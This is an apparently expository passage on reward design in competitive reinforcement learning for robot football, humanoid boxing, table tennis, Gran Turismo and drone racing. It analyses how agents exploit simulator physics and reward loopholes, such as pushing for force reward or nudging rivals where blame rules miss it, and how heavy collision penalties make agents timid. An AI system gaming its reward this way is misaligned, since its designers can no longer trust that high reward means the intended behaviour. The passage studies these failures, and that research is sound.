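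They wrote the rules into the behaviour in a similar way. When the opponents have a free kick, the player that would normally go to the ball forms a wall at the legal distance. The kick-off is indirect, so another player moves up to take the second touch. If a referee sends a robot off temporarily, its teammates divide its area between them, and each tactic lists which positions to leave empty first. The paper describes no policy that learned to avoid fouls. The learned skills move the robot, while hand-written code determines where it should go and how the team responds to a penalty.

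B-Human received 0.4 penalties per game at RoboCup, the fewest of any team. This is consistent with careful positioning, but B-Human also won six of its eight games by nine goals or more, so it may have faced few close contests for the ball.

### Which exploits transfer removes

Transferring a behaviour from simulation to a real robot shows only whether it works under real physics, which is one of the three questions for telling a tactic from an exploit. This test is most useful when failure is quick and visible, as when the OP3 leaned forward and fell.

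Domain randomisation applies part of this test before anyone risks a robot. Suppose a gait gains g when the floor suits it and loses l when it does not. If a share q of the simulated floors suit it, training favours the gait only when

q g > (1 − q) l.

Haarnoja and colleagues varied the simulated floor's friction between 0.5 and 1. If they chose values evenly over that range, a gait that needed friction above 0.9 would suit only a fifth of the floors, so to be worth learning it would have to gain more than four times as much on those floors as it lost on the others. This variation discourages exploits that depend on one precise setting, but not exploits of an error that all the settings share. For example, the simulated motors supplied the requested torque whatever the friction, so the policy's reliance on a full battery could show up only on the physical robot.

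As the camera policy shows, a failed transfer is also weak evidence that a behaviour was an exploit. A designer who discards everything that fails on the robot will lose some good tactics. Changing one condition at a time, such as the lighting or the friction, helps identify which change stops the behaviour from working.

Wear is much harder to catch because the behaviour works at first. If a kick has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a gear, a test of ten kicks will show no damage about 90 per cent of the time. The robot may score on all ten, and a researcher who measures only goals would choose that kick over a gentler one. A penalty helps only with damage the designer anticipated. The knee penalty protected the knees, but the hips continued to work loose.

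Robots can still foul after transfer to hardware, because pushing an opponent or standing in its way relies on ordinary mechanics, as does rolling to the ball. A larger robot may foul more effectively because it is heavier. Boxing is even harder to test on hardware, since the aim is to hit the opponent. Designers of racing agents have to decide how heavily to penalize collisions.

Designers can rule out some of these behaviours without assigning them a penalty. Haarnoja and colleagues gave no reward for goals scored from the ground, and Su and colleagues blocked movements that would lead to a collision. Both rules apply no matter how much reward the next goal would bring. But each covers only the case its designers described, and a robot that blocks a defender by standing still breaks neither. At RoboCup, a human referee can judge a kind of contact that no one foresaw and send the robot off.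 A policy trained only in simulation has no referee during training unless the designers add one to the game.

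## Humanoid boxing

In the football projects, designers mostly discouraged bad movement by penalizing it. This is harder in boxing, because a boxer is supposed to hit its opponent hard. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead limited a humanoid, when competing, to movements learned from recordings of professional boxers.

The approach has a precedent in computer animation. In *Control Strategies for Physically Simulated Characters Performing Two-player Competitive Sports*, Won, Gopinath and Hodgins (2021) trained simulated boxers and fencers first on basic skills and then on strategy for a whole bout. Their athletes existed only in simulation, whereas Yin and colleagues wanted movements that a physical Unitree G1 could also carry out. The G1 is the 29-motor humanoid whose simulated copy plays tag in MJTag.

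Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026) published *RoboStriker* in January and revised it in August. The revision added agents that control the joints directly but earn a reward for human-like style, and a test of how detailed the movement codes should be. It also weakened the conclusion that training will converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, which it offers only as an interpretation that holds if each update comes close to a best response. The results below are from the August version. The reward weights are from January, because the August version refers readers to a project page for them.

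### From recorded boxers to movement codes

The first stage trains a tracker, a policy that imitates recorded movement. Professional boxers wore motion-capture suits and performed punches, defensive moves and footwork. According to the January version, this produced 46 clips totalling about 14 minutes. Mirroring each clip left to right doubled that to the roughly 30 minutes that the August version reports. The tracker earns more reward when the robot's pose and speed match the recording more closely. An episode ends early if the robot's base drops more than 25 centimetres below its recorded height, so the tracker gets almost no practice at anything except upright boxing.

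The second stage compresses the tracker's skills. An encoder turns the robot's state and the next few recorded poses into a code of 32 numbers. A decoder takes the code and the robot's joint readings and is trained to reproduce the tracker's 29 joint commands. Every code is scaled to length 1, so the codes lie on a sphere in 32 dimensions. A third network, the prior, learns which codes are typical for the robot's current posture.

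In the third stage the decoder is frozen, and a new policy chooses a code 50 times a second. It observes where its fists are relative to the opponent's torso and where the opponent's fists are relative to its own. It does not choose the code from nothing, but adds an adjustment Δz to the prior's suggestion z_p and rescales the sum:

z = (z_p + Δz) / ‖z_p + Δz‖.

The policy is first trained against a stationary opponent, then through neural fictitious self-play. Each boxer has one network that learns the best response to its opponent and a second that imitates the average of the boxer's past best responses. The opponent plays a mixture of the two, so a boxer gains less by specialising against the opponent's latest behaviour. The proportions are unclear because the published formula uses the average network for 10 per cent of the play, while the pseudocode uses it for 90 per cent.

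### The game over codes

Choosing codes instead of joint commands turns boxing into a slightly different game. Let s be the state, z₁ and z₂ the two boxers' codes, and D the decoder. Player i's utility, its payoff at one step, is

uⁱ(s, z₁, z₂) = uⁱ_env(s, D(s, z₁), D(s, z₂)),

where uⁱ_env is the payoff in the original game. In words, a pair of codes is worth whatever the original game pays for the joint commands that the decoder makes from them.

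The restriction therefore changes which movements are available but not the reward for any movement. If the original reward is too high for some behaviour that the decoder can produce, it remains too high under the restriction.

The formula also limits what an equilibrium would guarantee. No opponent that uses the same codes can exploit a boxer at equilibrium, but an opponent that controls its joints freely can make moves that the restricted game excludes. The sumo experiments showed that an opponent can win just by taking very odd positions that disrupt its victim's behavior.

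### What counts as a hit

The January version lists these terms for the competitive stage:

| Term | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Facing | 1 when squarely facing the opponent, less when turned away | 1.2 |
| Approach | Up to 1 for moving towards the opponent at 1 m/s, 0 for moving away | 0.5 |
| Punching motion | Higher the closer a fist is to the opponent's torso, but close to 0 unless the fist is moving towards it | 1.5 |
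| Hit | 1 for a valid hit | 50 |
| Being hit | −1 for a valid hit by the opponent | 8 |
| Force difference | Force on the opponent's torso minus force on one's own | 0.3 |
| Knock-down | +1 if the opponent is down, −1 if the boxer itself is | 0.3 |

The team warn that a reward for contact alone often leads to pushing, leaning and passive collisions. A hit therefore has to meet three conditions at once:

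- the force on the boxer's wrist is above 1;
- the force on the opponent's torso is above 1;
- the wrist is moving towards the opponent's torso at more than 1 metre per second, measured relative to the boxer's own torso.

The last condition rules out walking into the opponent with an outstretched arm, because the arm then moves at the same speed as the body. But the two force conditions do not require the boxer's wrist to touch the opponent's torso. A boxer could meet all three conditions by leaning its shoulder on the opponent's chest while jabbing at the opponent's raised arm.

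Because the force term has no speed condition, it may also encourage the pushing that the hit rule excludes. If force is measured in newtons and uncapped, a steady 50-newton push with the hands earns a reward of 15 per step, or 750 after one second, which is as much as 15 hits.

These rewards are not zero-sum, although Yin and colleagues define boxing as a strictly zero-sum game. A hit gives the attacker 50 and takes 8 from the other boxer, so if each boxer lands one punch, both gain 42. Both also receive the facing reward, which can reach 60 per second at 50 steps per second. A boxer that stands still and faces its opponent can therefore earn, in under a second, as much as it would from a hit.

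This makes attacking unattractive for a clumsy boxer. Suppose ten seconds remain, a fall ends the bout and each hit counts once. Ignoring discounting and the smaller terms, a fall forfeits 600 in facing rewards. A boxer that lands 14 per cent of its punches gains 7 on average from an attempt, so punching is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 1.2 percentage points to the risk of falling. A boxer that lands 68 per cent can accept an added risk of nearly 6 points. Yin and colleagues do not report trading, pushing or stalling by the full system, and the weights may have changed by August.

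### Results against unrestricted agents

In the evaluation, the first boxer to touch the floor with anything but its feet loses. The table gives the full system's win rate against four other versions, and how well each version boxed against a common opponent, an agent that uses the codes but was trained by simple self-play. A punch counted as landed if its force exceeded 10 newtons. A boxer counted as engaged when it was 0.5 to 1.2 metres from its opponent and facing within about 26 degrees of it.

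| Version | RoboStriker's win rate against it | Punches landed | Time engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RoboStriker | – | 68.5% | 82.4% |
| Codes, no style reward | 82.4% | 49.0% | 72.0% |
| Codes, no practice before self-play | 98.5% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| 29 joints with style reward | 92.5% | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| 29 joints, no style reward | 100% | 14.2% | 31.5% |

The January version contained most of the same win rates but described them as averages over 20 bouts. That cannot be right, because a win rate over 20 bouts would be a multiple of 5 per cent, and 98.5 per cent, for example, is not. The August version describes them as averages over 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts each.

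Since a bout ends with a fall, the 100 per cent figure means that the direct-control agent always fell first. It does not show how often RoboStriker knocked it over and how often it fell on its own. The January stability scores suggest that balance was a large part of the problem, as they correspond to a steady tilt of about 14 degrees for RoboStriker and 56 degrees for the direct-control agent.

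The style reward, like the Booster T1's motion prior, favours movement that resembles the recordings. It doubled the direct-control agent's landing rate but left that agent far behind the one using codes. One likely reason is that the agent can give up style reward to land more hits. The style reward adds at most 0.2 per step after weighting, while a hit adds 40, so one hit makes up for four seconds of completely inhuman movement. An agent using codes can't make this trade, because the decoder limits what the policy can do however large the reward for a hit is.

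The agent that skipped practice won with little boxing, because staying upright and out of range was enough. It was engaged only 12 per cent of the time and landed one punch in twenty, yet it beat the direct-control agent in 94.2 per cent of their bouts. It also won 51.3 per cent of its bouts against the direct-control agent with a style reward, which landed nearly six times as large a share of its punches. The landing and engagement figures are therefore better evidence of boxing than the high win rates over direct control, which are good evidence of better balance.

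### A test in another arena

*HoloBoxing* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the released RoboStriker policy in its own simulated league under a stricter scoring rule. To score, a hand must deliver an impulse of 5 newton-seconds to the opponent's head or torso within 20 milliseconds, an average force of 250 newtons. A steady push of 100 newtons would deliver only 2 newton-seconds in that time and would not score. A hand that scores cannot score again for 200 milliseconds. A boxer that stays down for three seconds loses by knockout.

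RoboStriker scored 337 hits and conceded 29, so it had clearly learned to punch rather than just collect reward for light touches. Yet it lost 22 of its 50 bouts. In ten bouts against a policy that had trained for seven minutes on top of an existing movement controller, RoboStriker landed 85 hits and took 4, but it fell six times while its opponent fell twice, and it lost four of the bouts.

The seven-minute policy won four league bouts without scoring a hit, which these rules allow only by knockout. It had trained against a frozen copy of itself, so it had not learned to exploit any particular rival. The falls may be partly due to the change of simulator, because Ma and colleagues did not retrain the outside policies for their arena. Even so, movement codes that kept a robot stable in one simulator did not keep it reliably upright in another.

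### Two robots in a room

Yin and colleagues also put two physical G1s in a motion-capture room. Cameras tracked markers on each pelvis 100 times a second, and the policies ran on the robots' own processors. Both robots began under a stiff standing controller to avoid a jolt when the boxing policy took over. During training, the team had varied contact properties, joint errors and each robot's centre of mass, and pushed the simulated robots at random.

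The published images and the clips on the *RoboStriker* project page show the robots exchanging punches. Yin and colleagues describe the movement as stable but do not report the number of bouts, hits, falls or breakages. The trials show that the policy can run on hardware, but not how often it works or whether it wears out the robots' joints.

The *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) presents a later system that divides the work differently. A planner such as HoloBoxing sets target positions only for a real G1's pelvis, wrists and ankles, and a general movement controller determines the rest of the motion. The report describes smooth punches and evasive footwork over several exchanges but also gives no trial counts.

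### What the restriction rules out

The movements a motion prior excludes depend on what the designers chose to record. A boxing policy that can act only through the decoder can hardly flail, roll or crawl, because the boxing recordings cover only stances, steps, punches and defence. The simulated footballers could roll despite their motion prior, because their recordings included some movement on the ground.

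A motion prior therefore helps guard against physics exploits, but only indirectly, because it does not test whether the simulated forces are realistic. The tracker also learned in a simulator, and its reward mostly compares poses and speeds. If a boxer's feet grip the simulated floor better than a real one, the tracker can reproduce a human-looking pivot that a real robot could not perform. Catching this still requires randomizing friction during training and running trials on hardware.

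A policy can also easily exploit a set of movement codes by combining them in odd sequences, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*. In their example, a robot running for the ball switches back and forth between different ways of stepping. The robot succeeds at the task, but its overall motion is jittery, even though each step may resemble a recording.

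Their remedy is to keep the policy close to what is usual in each posture. If μ is the prior's average code and σ its spread, the decoder receives

μ + λσ · tanh(a),

where a is the policy's choice and λ a fixed limit. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no number in the code can move more than λ spreads from its average. RoboStriker's rescaling is looser. It keeps the code on the sphere, but a large enough Δz can reach any point there, including codes that make little sense in the current posture.

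These limits don't change the rules of the contest, so a boxer can still stall, lean or trade punches with humanlike movements, as human boxers do. Preventing these tactics takes a better hit rule, a penalty for passivity or a referee.

### Does human movement limit discovery?

The objection to motion priors is that they limit discovery as well as misbehaviour. Yin and colleagues checked snapshots of the simulation for slips, counters and rhythmic footwork, and concluded in the January version of their paper that slip-and-counter tactics had emerged. These are standard boxing techniques, and although self-play may have taught the robots when to use them, the movements came largely from the recordings. The team also counted unnatural postures as a fault, so they would have marked down a useful technique that no human uses.

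Such techniques may well exist, since a G1 has different proportions from a boxer and does not feel pain. A prior built from human footballers would probably have excluded the OP3's fast turn on the corner of one foot, along with the falls it caused. In humanoid tag, where the agents had no prior, the designers could not tell which odd movements were exploits and which were bad play. A prior largely avoids this problem by excluding odd movements, but it also excludes any that work well.

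The argument for restriction is that the unrestricted boxers discovered very little. The agent has 29 joints to control and a bout ends at the first fall, so most experiments end before the agent learns anything about boxing. On this view, the codes make discovery possible by letting the agent try out tactics instead of falling over.

Yin and colleagues' test of code size gives some support to both sides:

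| Numbers in the code | Average tracking error | Win rate against 32 numbers | Punches landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 mm | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| 16 | 86 mm | 23.6% | 33.4% |
| 32 | 39 mm | – | 68.5% |
| 64 | 35 mm | 39.2% | 52.0% |

Small codes were too coarse to express good boxing. Codes of 64 numbers reproduced the recordings slightly better than codes of 32 but produced weaker boxers, which the team attributes to slower learning in a larger space. If so, longer training might reverse the result. Longer training might also let humanoids learn to box by commanding their joints directly, since the tag humanoids learned to sprint and dodge that way. The boxing comparison therefore shows only that restriction helps within one training budget.

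Designers can also loosen the restriction for only part of the body. Zhang and colleagues let their tennis policy control the racket wrist directly, because their recordings of five amateur players captured wrist movement poorly. They trained the rest of the body to tolerate any wrist movement, and penalised large corrections. The policy could then find strokes that were not in the recordings, while its legs stayed within the range of recorded movements.

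Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, train agents to discover skills by playing the game. One network learns a small set of skills and another chooses among them. Both train against past versions of themselves. Switching between skills produced combinations that the team had not designed. In Ma and colleagues' league, Rho and Kim's boxing policy won 20 bouts and lost 25, scoring 69 hits and conceding 155. The arena was unfamiliar to the policy, so this is only weak evidence that skills discovered in play are worse than recorded ones.

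### Separating strokes from strategy in table tennis

When a boxer that uses codes beats one that does not, the result reflects both balance and strategy. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) separated the two in table tennis. They first trained a simulated G1 to return the ball to any requested point. It then practised in rallies against a copy of itself, with targets chosen regardless of where the opponent stood. They then froze this stroke policy and trained a second policy only to choose one of nine landing areas for each return.

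The strategy policy earned +1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost, with no reward for aiming at corners or away from the opponent. It won 88.9 per cent of points against a player that always aimed for the centre, 81.9 per cent against one that aimed at random, and 73.1 per cent against one that always aimed for the area farthest from its opponent. All four players used the same frozen strokes, so only the choice of target can explain the difference. The nearest equivalent in boxing is RoboStriker's record against agents that used the same codes but simpler kinds of self-play. It won 76.2 per cent of bouts against agents trained only against the latest opponent and 68.5 per cent against agents trained against a uniform mixture of past opponents.

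Freezing the strokes did not by itself make the objective safe. Dong and colleagues also gave a reward of 0.02 for each legal return, with a discount factor of 0.99 per decision. If neither player ever missed, an endless rally would be worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, twice as much as winning the point at once. In single-ball tests, however, 99.2 per cent of returns were legal, and at that rate a long rally between equal players is worth about 0.77. A risky shot that either wins or loses the point would then have to win about 88 per cent of the time to be worth trying. The reward therefore favours safe returns over risky shots, though the win rates show that the policy still learned to win points.

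The system, running on a real G1 with cameras tracking the ball and the opponent, beat one recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. Three games are too few to tell whether the player was learning to beat it. The simulated ball had no spin, so the robot never trained against one of the most useful techniques in human table tennis.

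## Car and drone racing

Racing allows more contact than table tennis, where players never touch, but less than boxing, where they score by hitting each other. A driver who pushes a rival off the road can expect a penalty. The written rules do not settle every case, so human stewards review each incident and decide who, if anyone, was at fault. A designer who wants an agent to race fairly has to express those judgements as a reward.

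In 2021 Sony AI trained an agent called Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, to drive in the PlayStation 4 game Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes how the agent learned to beat four of the world's best players.

### The simulator and the reward

Gran Turismo Sport simulates up to 20 cars and updates their motion 60 times a second. It runs only on consoles and only in real time, so Wurman and colleagues trained their racing policies on 21 PlayStations for 7 to 12 days. Each policy sets the steering and either the throttle or the brake ten times a second. It observes the shape of the track ahead and the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars.

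The training program computes a weighted sum of the following terms. Some of the terms differ at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, where the cars exceed 300 km/h.

| Term | Value before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or 0 while the car is off the track |
| Leaving the track | Minus time off the track × speed squared (speed alone at Sarthe) |
| Touching a wall | Minus time in contact × speed squared |
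| Tyre slip | Minus a measure of sliding (not used at Sarthe) |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby car, minus metres lost to it |
| Any collision | −1 for contact with another car |
| Rear-end collision | Minus the squared difference in velocity, for hitting a car in front |
| Unsporting collision | −1 for contact that was probably the agent's fault (Sarthe only) |

The penalty for leaving the track discourages the agent from cutting corners. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, a 2024 paper on solo driving, describes its wall penalty as a way to stop the agent from using walls to change direction quickly. This manoeuvre is a physics exploit because it would damage a real car.

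An agent trained with the progress reward but no passing reward learned to follow a fast car ahead of it, which earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. This was fixed by adding the passing term, which rewards gaining ground and penalizes losing it by the same amount. Two cars that keep swapping places therefore gain no net reward from it, as in potential-based shaping.

No term in the reward function depends on finishing position. The discount factor is 0.9896 per step, so a metre gained 10 seconds from now counts for 35 per cent of a metre gained immediately, and one gained 30 seconds from now for only 4 per cent. Wurman and colleagues noticed that GT Sophy took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when that left the rival enough room to pass it back. The steep discounting may explain this weakness.

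### Why penalising every collision makes a driver timid

The game registers when the agent has touched another car, but not who caused the contact. Sony AI therefore penalized its first racing agents for every collision. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), these agents sometimes braked needlessly near other cars or gave way when one approached. When the team made the penalty very large as a demonstration, an agent pulled over, waited for the others to pass and then drove alone.

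Pulling over is a sensible response to that reward. Another driver can cause a collision at any time, and the agent is penalized regardless of fault, so its safest course is to stay away from other cars. A rival who notices this can take a corner by steering towards the agent, which will brake to avoid contact. The rival risks a penalty from the stewards only if the cars touch.

### Why the simulator cannot assign blame

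Penalising only the collisions that the agent causes is difficult because the game cannot compute blame from physical measurements alone. Suppose a car brakes slightly early for a corner and the car behind hits it. The game records both speeds and the moment of contact exactly, but a steward also has to decide whether the second driver should have expected the early braking and how much the contact affected both cars' races.

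Sony AI considered training a classifier to predict who was at fault in a collision, but did not have enough labelled examples. The team then wrote rules by hand, based on its data and conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit other cars without a penalty. Wurman and colleagues report that the policies became much too aggressive as the team tried to model blame more accurately.

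Sony AI does not list the loopholes, but one could arise if, for example, the car behind were always penalized for a collision. The leading driver could then brake sharply to cause a collision without receiving a penalty.

### A nudge at three penalty weights

Some invented numbers show how the weight of a collision penalty changes what an agent should do. Suppose a place is worth 10 and the agent is behind one rival. It has three options:

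- It can stay behind, which is worth 0.
- It can try a clean pass, which works 40 per cent of the time and leads to accidental contact 20 per cent of the time.
- It can nudge the rival wide, which works 55 per cent of the time and always involves contact.

If every contact costs w, a clean pass is worth 4 − 0.2w on average and a nudge is worth 5.5 − w.

| Penalty w | Nudge | Clean pass | Best choice |
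|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.8 | Nudge |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | Clean pass |
| 25 | −19.5 | −1.0 | Stay behind |

The agent earns the most reward by nudging its rival when the contact penalty w is below about 1.9, by attempting a clean pass when w is between about 1.9 and 20, and by staying behind when w is above 20. These limits depend on how the rival drives. If the rival swerves at anyone who tries to pass, so that 80 per cent of clean attempts end in contact, the expected reward for a clean attempt is 4 − 0.8w. At a penalty of 10, which works well against an ordinary rival, the agent then does best to stay behind.

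A rule that always assigned blame correctly would solve the problem, because a clean pass would still be worth 4 whatever the rival did. But if the rule misses one kind of nudge, that nudge is worth 5.5 no matter how large the penalty is.

Sony AI eventually combined the two approaches, with a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for contact that was more clearly the agent's fault. In the example, if any contact carries a penalty of 2 and contact that the rule attributes to the agent carries a further 8, a nudge that the rule detects is worth −4.5. An undetected nudge is worth 3.5, slightly less than a clean pass at 3.6. The combination still fails against the swerving rival, because a clean pass is then worth only 2.4 while an undetected nudge is still worth 3.5.

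GT Sophy's rear-end penalty grows with the square of the speed difference, so a bump at 4 metres per second is penalised 16 times as heavily as one at 1 metre per second. At Sarthe, the unsporting-collision penalty applies to rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, and to any collision in a curve unless another car hit the agent from behind. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalty, the agents became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

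### Training opponents as part of the objective

Ordinary self-play did not prepare GT Sophy to race against people. Copies of the agent brake at the same point, so one can follow another closely and fairly safely. But a human may brake a fraction of a second earlier, in which case the agent hits the car from behind and is penalised. Wurman and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game such as chess, a player is not penalised for an opponent's mistake.

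The researchers trained the agent against a mixture of policies from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. They also deliberately set up situations that were too rare to leave to chance, using simple scripted drivers to hold particular lines. To pass by slipstreaming, for example, a driver has to follow a rival closely down a long straight, which reduces air resistance, and then pull out. If the rival always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left.

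Sony AI also trained five agents against each of three sets of opponents and raced them against the final GT Sophy. Agents trained only against the built-in drivers caused many collisions. Agents trained against crash-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually led to contact, so they kept away and raced poorly. Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents gave the best results for both speed and conduct. The choice of opponents can therefore make an agent reckless or timid even if the designers do not change the collision penalty.

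### The two contests of 2021

Just over a week before the first contest, Sony AI tested its agents against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents pushed other cars out of the way and blocked so aggressively that the testers expected them to be thrown out of the real event. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Gran Turismo's official website that "we all underestimated how hard it would be" to get sportsmanship right. The team switched to the combined collision penalties and trained new agents within the week.

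Each contest had four copies of GT Sophy race four leading Japanese players on three tracks, with double points at Sarthe.

| | 2 July 2021 | 21 October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Human team's score | 86 | 52 |
| GT Sophy team's score | 70 | 104 |
| Decisions against GT Sophy for contact | Two penalties, one warning | Two penalties at Sarthe |
| Decisions against the humans | One penalty | One penalty and two warnings at Sarthe |

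GT Sophy's score rose by almost half, but it received about as many penalties as before. The changes between the contests mainly affected how well it drove. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the July defeat to three faults:

- One car spun when it switched in mid-corner from a policy for driving alone to one for driving in traffic. The team replaced the two policies with a single larger network.
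- The cars slowed down when a rival was 40 to 80 metres ahead, a situation that had rarely come up in training. The team added practice at catching up and removed an input that told the agent only that some car was ahead.
- On the last lap at Sarthe, a GT Sophy car braked and let a human pass. Its training opponents had been too slow to attack from behind, so the team trained faster ones.

The third fault also made the agent too cautious, but it came from a lack of practice that no change to the collision penalty would have provided. The team also added a test that rejected any policy that braked under this kind of pressure.

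The crowded start at Sarthe remained difficult. In October, the cars began with a policy that handled the start well, then switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. The GT Sophy car that started first still collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place, but it recovered to win the race.

### How the stewards' judgements were used

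The stewards helped Sony AI write the penalty rules and gave out penalties on race day. The team saved thousands of policies during training and filtered them by lap time, time off the track and collisions. A committee then studied test results and videos, and the final candidates raced against test drivers. Comments from the test drivers and stewards influenced which policies Sony AI chose to race.

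Because these human judgements were not part of the reward, the agent did not train directly to exploit them. The designers could reject a policy for conduct they had no formula for. But this selection works only if training produces some policies that behave well, and in the week before the July contest it had produced none.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write reward functions for winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. They measured conduct by time in contact with other cars and time off the track, and set a limit for each at the worst value from five GT Sophy agents. The final agents stayed within both limits in all 10 runs when a person commented on the best agent after each round, but in only 3 of 10 when a language model gave the feedback. Time in contact is still a proxy for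 good conduct, since it doesn't distinguish who caused a collision.

### GT Sophy in public play

Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes GT Sophy's releases in Gran Turismo 7 after the contests. Players could race it on four circuits from February 2023, and it became a permanent part of the game that November. A version released in March 2025 supported more than 500 cars, and version 3.0 followed in a paid add-on in December 2025.

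Sony AI writes that it also trained the agent to show more sportsmanship, but its account includes no collision rates or player complaints. Ordinary players probably brake and steer less predictably than champions, so the record of the 2021 contests is weak evidence of how often GT Sophy hits them. Researchers, at least, still use the any-contact penalty. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that drives from camera images and receives a fixed penalty for touching another car, plus one that grows with the difference in speed.

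### Drones that train mainly to win

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, removed the progress reward and trained two simulated drones to race each other through a series of gates. A drone earns 10 for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It loses 2 for a crash that ends its race and 0.1 per step for lesser contact. There is also a small penalty for turning fast, although the signs in the published formula would make it a reward, presumably by mistake.

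Both test tracks have six gate passes per lap, so the leader earns 110 per lap and the follower 30, before penalties. A follower therefore gains 80 per lap if its rival crashes. A drone is penalized for its own crash but not for causing another's, as long as it avoids contact.

The drones learned to overtake and block, although the reward has no term for either. In one race between real drones, the leader swung wide as it entered a gate and forced its rival outwards into the frame. Pasumarti and colleagues present this as evidence of strategy, but they do not report how often the drones block. The move works under real physics and the designers approve of it, though a race steward might well object to it.

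The drones also flew more cautiously when they had nothing to gain from speed. The policy averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active rival and 5.3 after the rival had crashed. Its speed through the last gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4 metres per second.

### Winning compared with progress

Pasumarti and colleagues also trained drones to race alone, either with a standard reward for getting closer to the next gate or with the same sparse reward as the competing drones. The table shows the share of simulated three-lap runs that each type of drone completed.

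| Track | Progress reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex track | 98% | 94% |
| Complex track with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

The obstacles force a drone to fly away from the gate before it can reach it, and the progress reward penalises every metre it moves away. The drone would regain that reward by completing the detour, so the detour barely lowers its total reward. The difficulty probably arises during learning, when a drone that only half-finishes the detour scores worse than one that never starts it.

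Drones trained in competition with the sparse reward won an average of 91 per cent of their simulated races against the other types. On tracks without obstacles, they beat drones trained alone on the progress reward in all 50 races on the figure of eight and in 42 of 50 on the complex track. Adding a rival and an overtaking reward to the progress reward did not help.

The competing drones also transferred better to real hardware. Their average speed differed from simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the progress-trained drones. They also crashed less often and were the only ones to complete the real figure of eight with obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that a rival's unpredictable behaviour prepares a drone for the real world much as domain randomisation does. But the two policies differ both in their reward and in whether they trained with a rival, so the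 comparison cannot show which difference mattered. There were also only three races per pairing.

The sparse-reward policy still had trouble with unfamiliar opponents. One rival, trained with the progress and overtaking rewards, flew badly on real hardware and lost to every other type of policy. But all three of its races against the sparse-reward policy ended in draws because the sparse-reward policy crashed each time, twice when it had a clear lead.

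### Racing with more than two drones

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the progress reward and raced up to four real drones together at up to 22 metres per second. A drone earns a reward of 1 for each metre it flies towards the next gate. In a four-drone race, being first instead of last adds 0.0075 per step, or about 0.4 per second, and a drone covers roughly 15 metres each second. A drone therefore gains far more reward from flying fast than from being ahead.

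Two further reward terms discourage contact. One penalises a drone for coming within 20 centimetres of another, and the other for hitting it. A collision at 20 metres per second reduces the reward by 1.2, as much as losing 1.2 metres of progress. The drone loses much more if the collision ends its flight, as 90 per cent of simulated collisions between drones do, because it forfeits all later progress. Ramming another drone therefore usually ends the rammer's own race too, whereas a car in Gran Turismo may barely slow down when it nudges another, so the designers have to discourage nudging through the reward.

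This deterrent works only if the policy observes other drones and has learned to avoid them. Policies trained to fly alone all took the same line, and when four of them raced, they collided at the first gate 85 per cent of the time. Policies trained together in a group of four almost never hit their training partners, but against copies of themselves they completed only about 60 per cent of a race on average.

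Geles and colleagues trained a drone-racing policy in a league. Three quarters of the time, it raced against its own past versions. Otherwise, its opponents came from a group of 20 fixed policies, including reckless ones trained alone. In simulated races with one to eight drones, the league policy crashed 23 per cent of the time, while solo-trained policies crashed 78 per cent of the time. Policies that trained only against their own past versions did about as well as the league policy in four-drone races but worse in larger ones.

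On the real track, the league policy raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The table gives the average share of a three-lap race that each completed before crashing.

| Race | League policy | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 100% |
| One against one | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 92% | 58% |

Schaepper said that falling behind early pushes a human pilot into riskier lines, which is consistent with his crashes. The comparison covers only nine races against him, and the drones received exact positions from motion-capture cameras while he flew using video.

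Geles and colleagues attribute the drones' caution to self-play "without explicit safety constraints", but their reward penalises both closeness and collisions. Lowering the weight of the closeness penalty, which also affects the collision penalty, led to faster laps and more crashes. The solo-trained policies won the largest share of 64,000 simulated four-drone races, although they failed to finish most of them. A competition that counted only wins could therefore favour the solo-trained policies, while one that also gave points for finishing would favour the league policy.

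## Training games in which agents share an interest

Even rival agents can share an interest. Two racing drones, for example, both lose reward when they collide. Designers create shared interests deliberately when they put agents on a team or train one agent to set tasks for another. Agents that share an interest can raise their rewards together in a way that defeats the purpose of the training. On a team with one shared reward, an agent can also earn as much as its teammates while doing very little.

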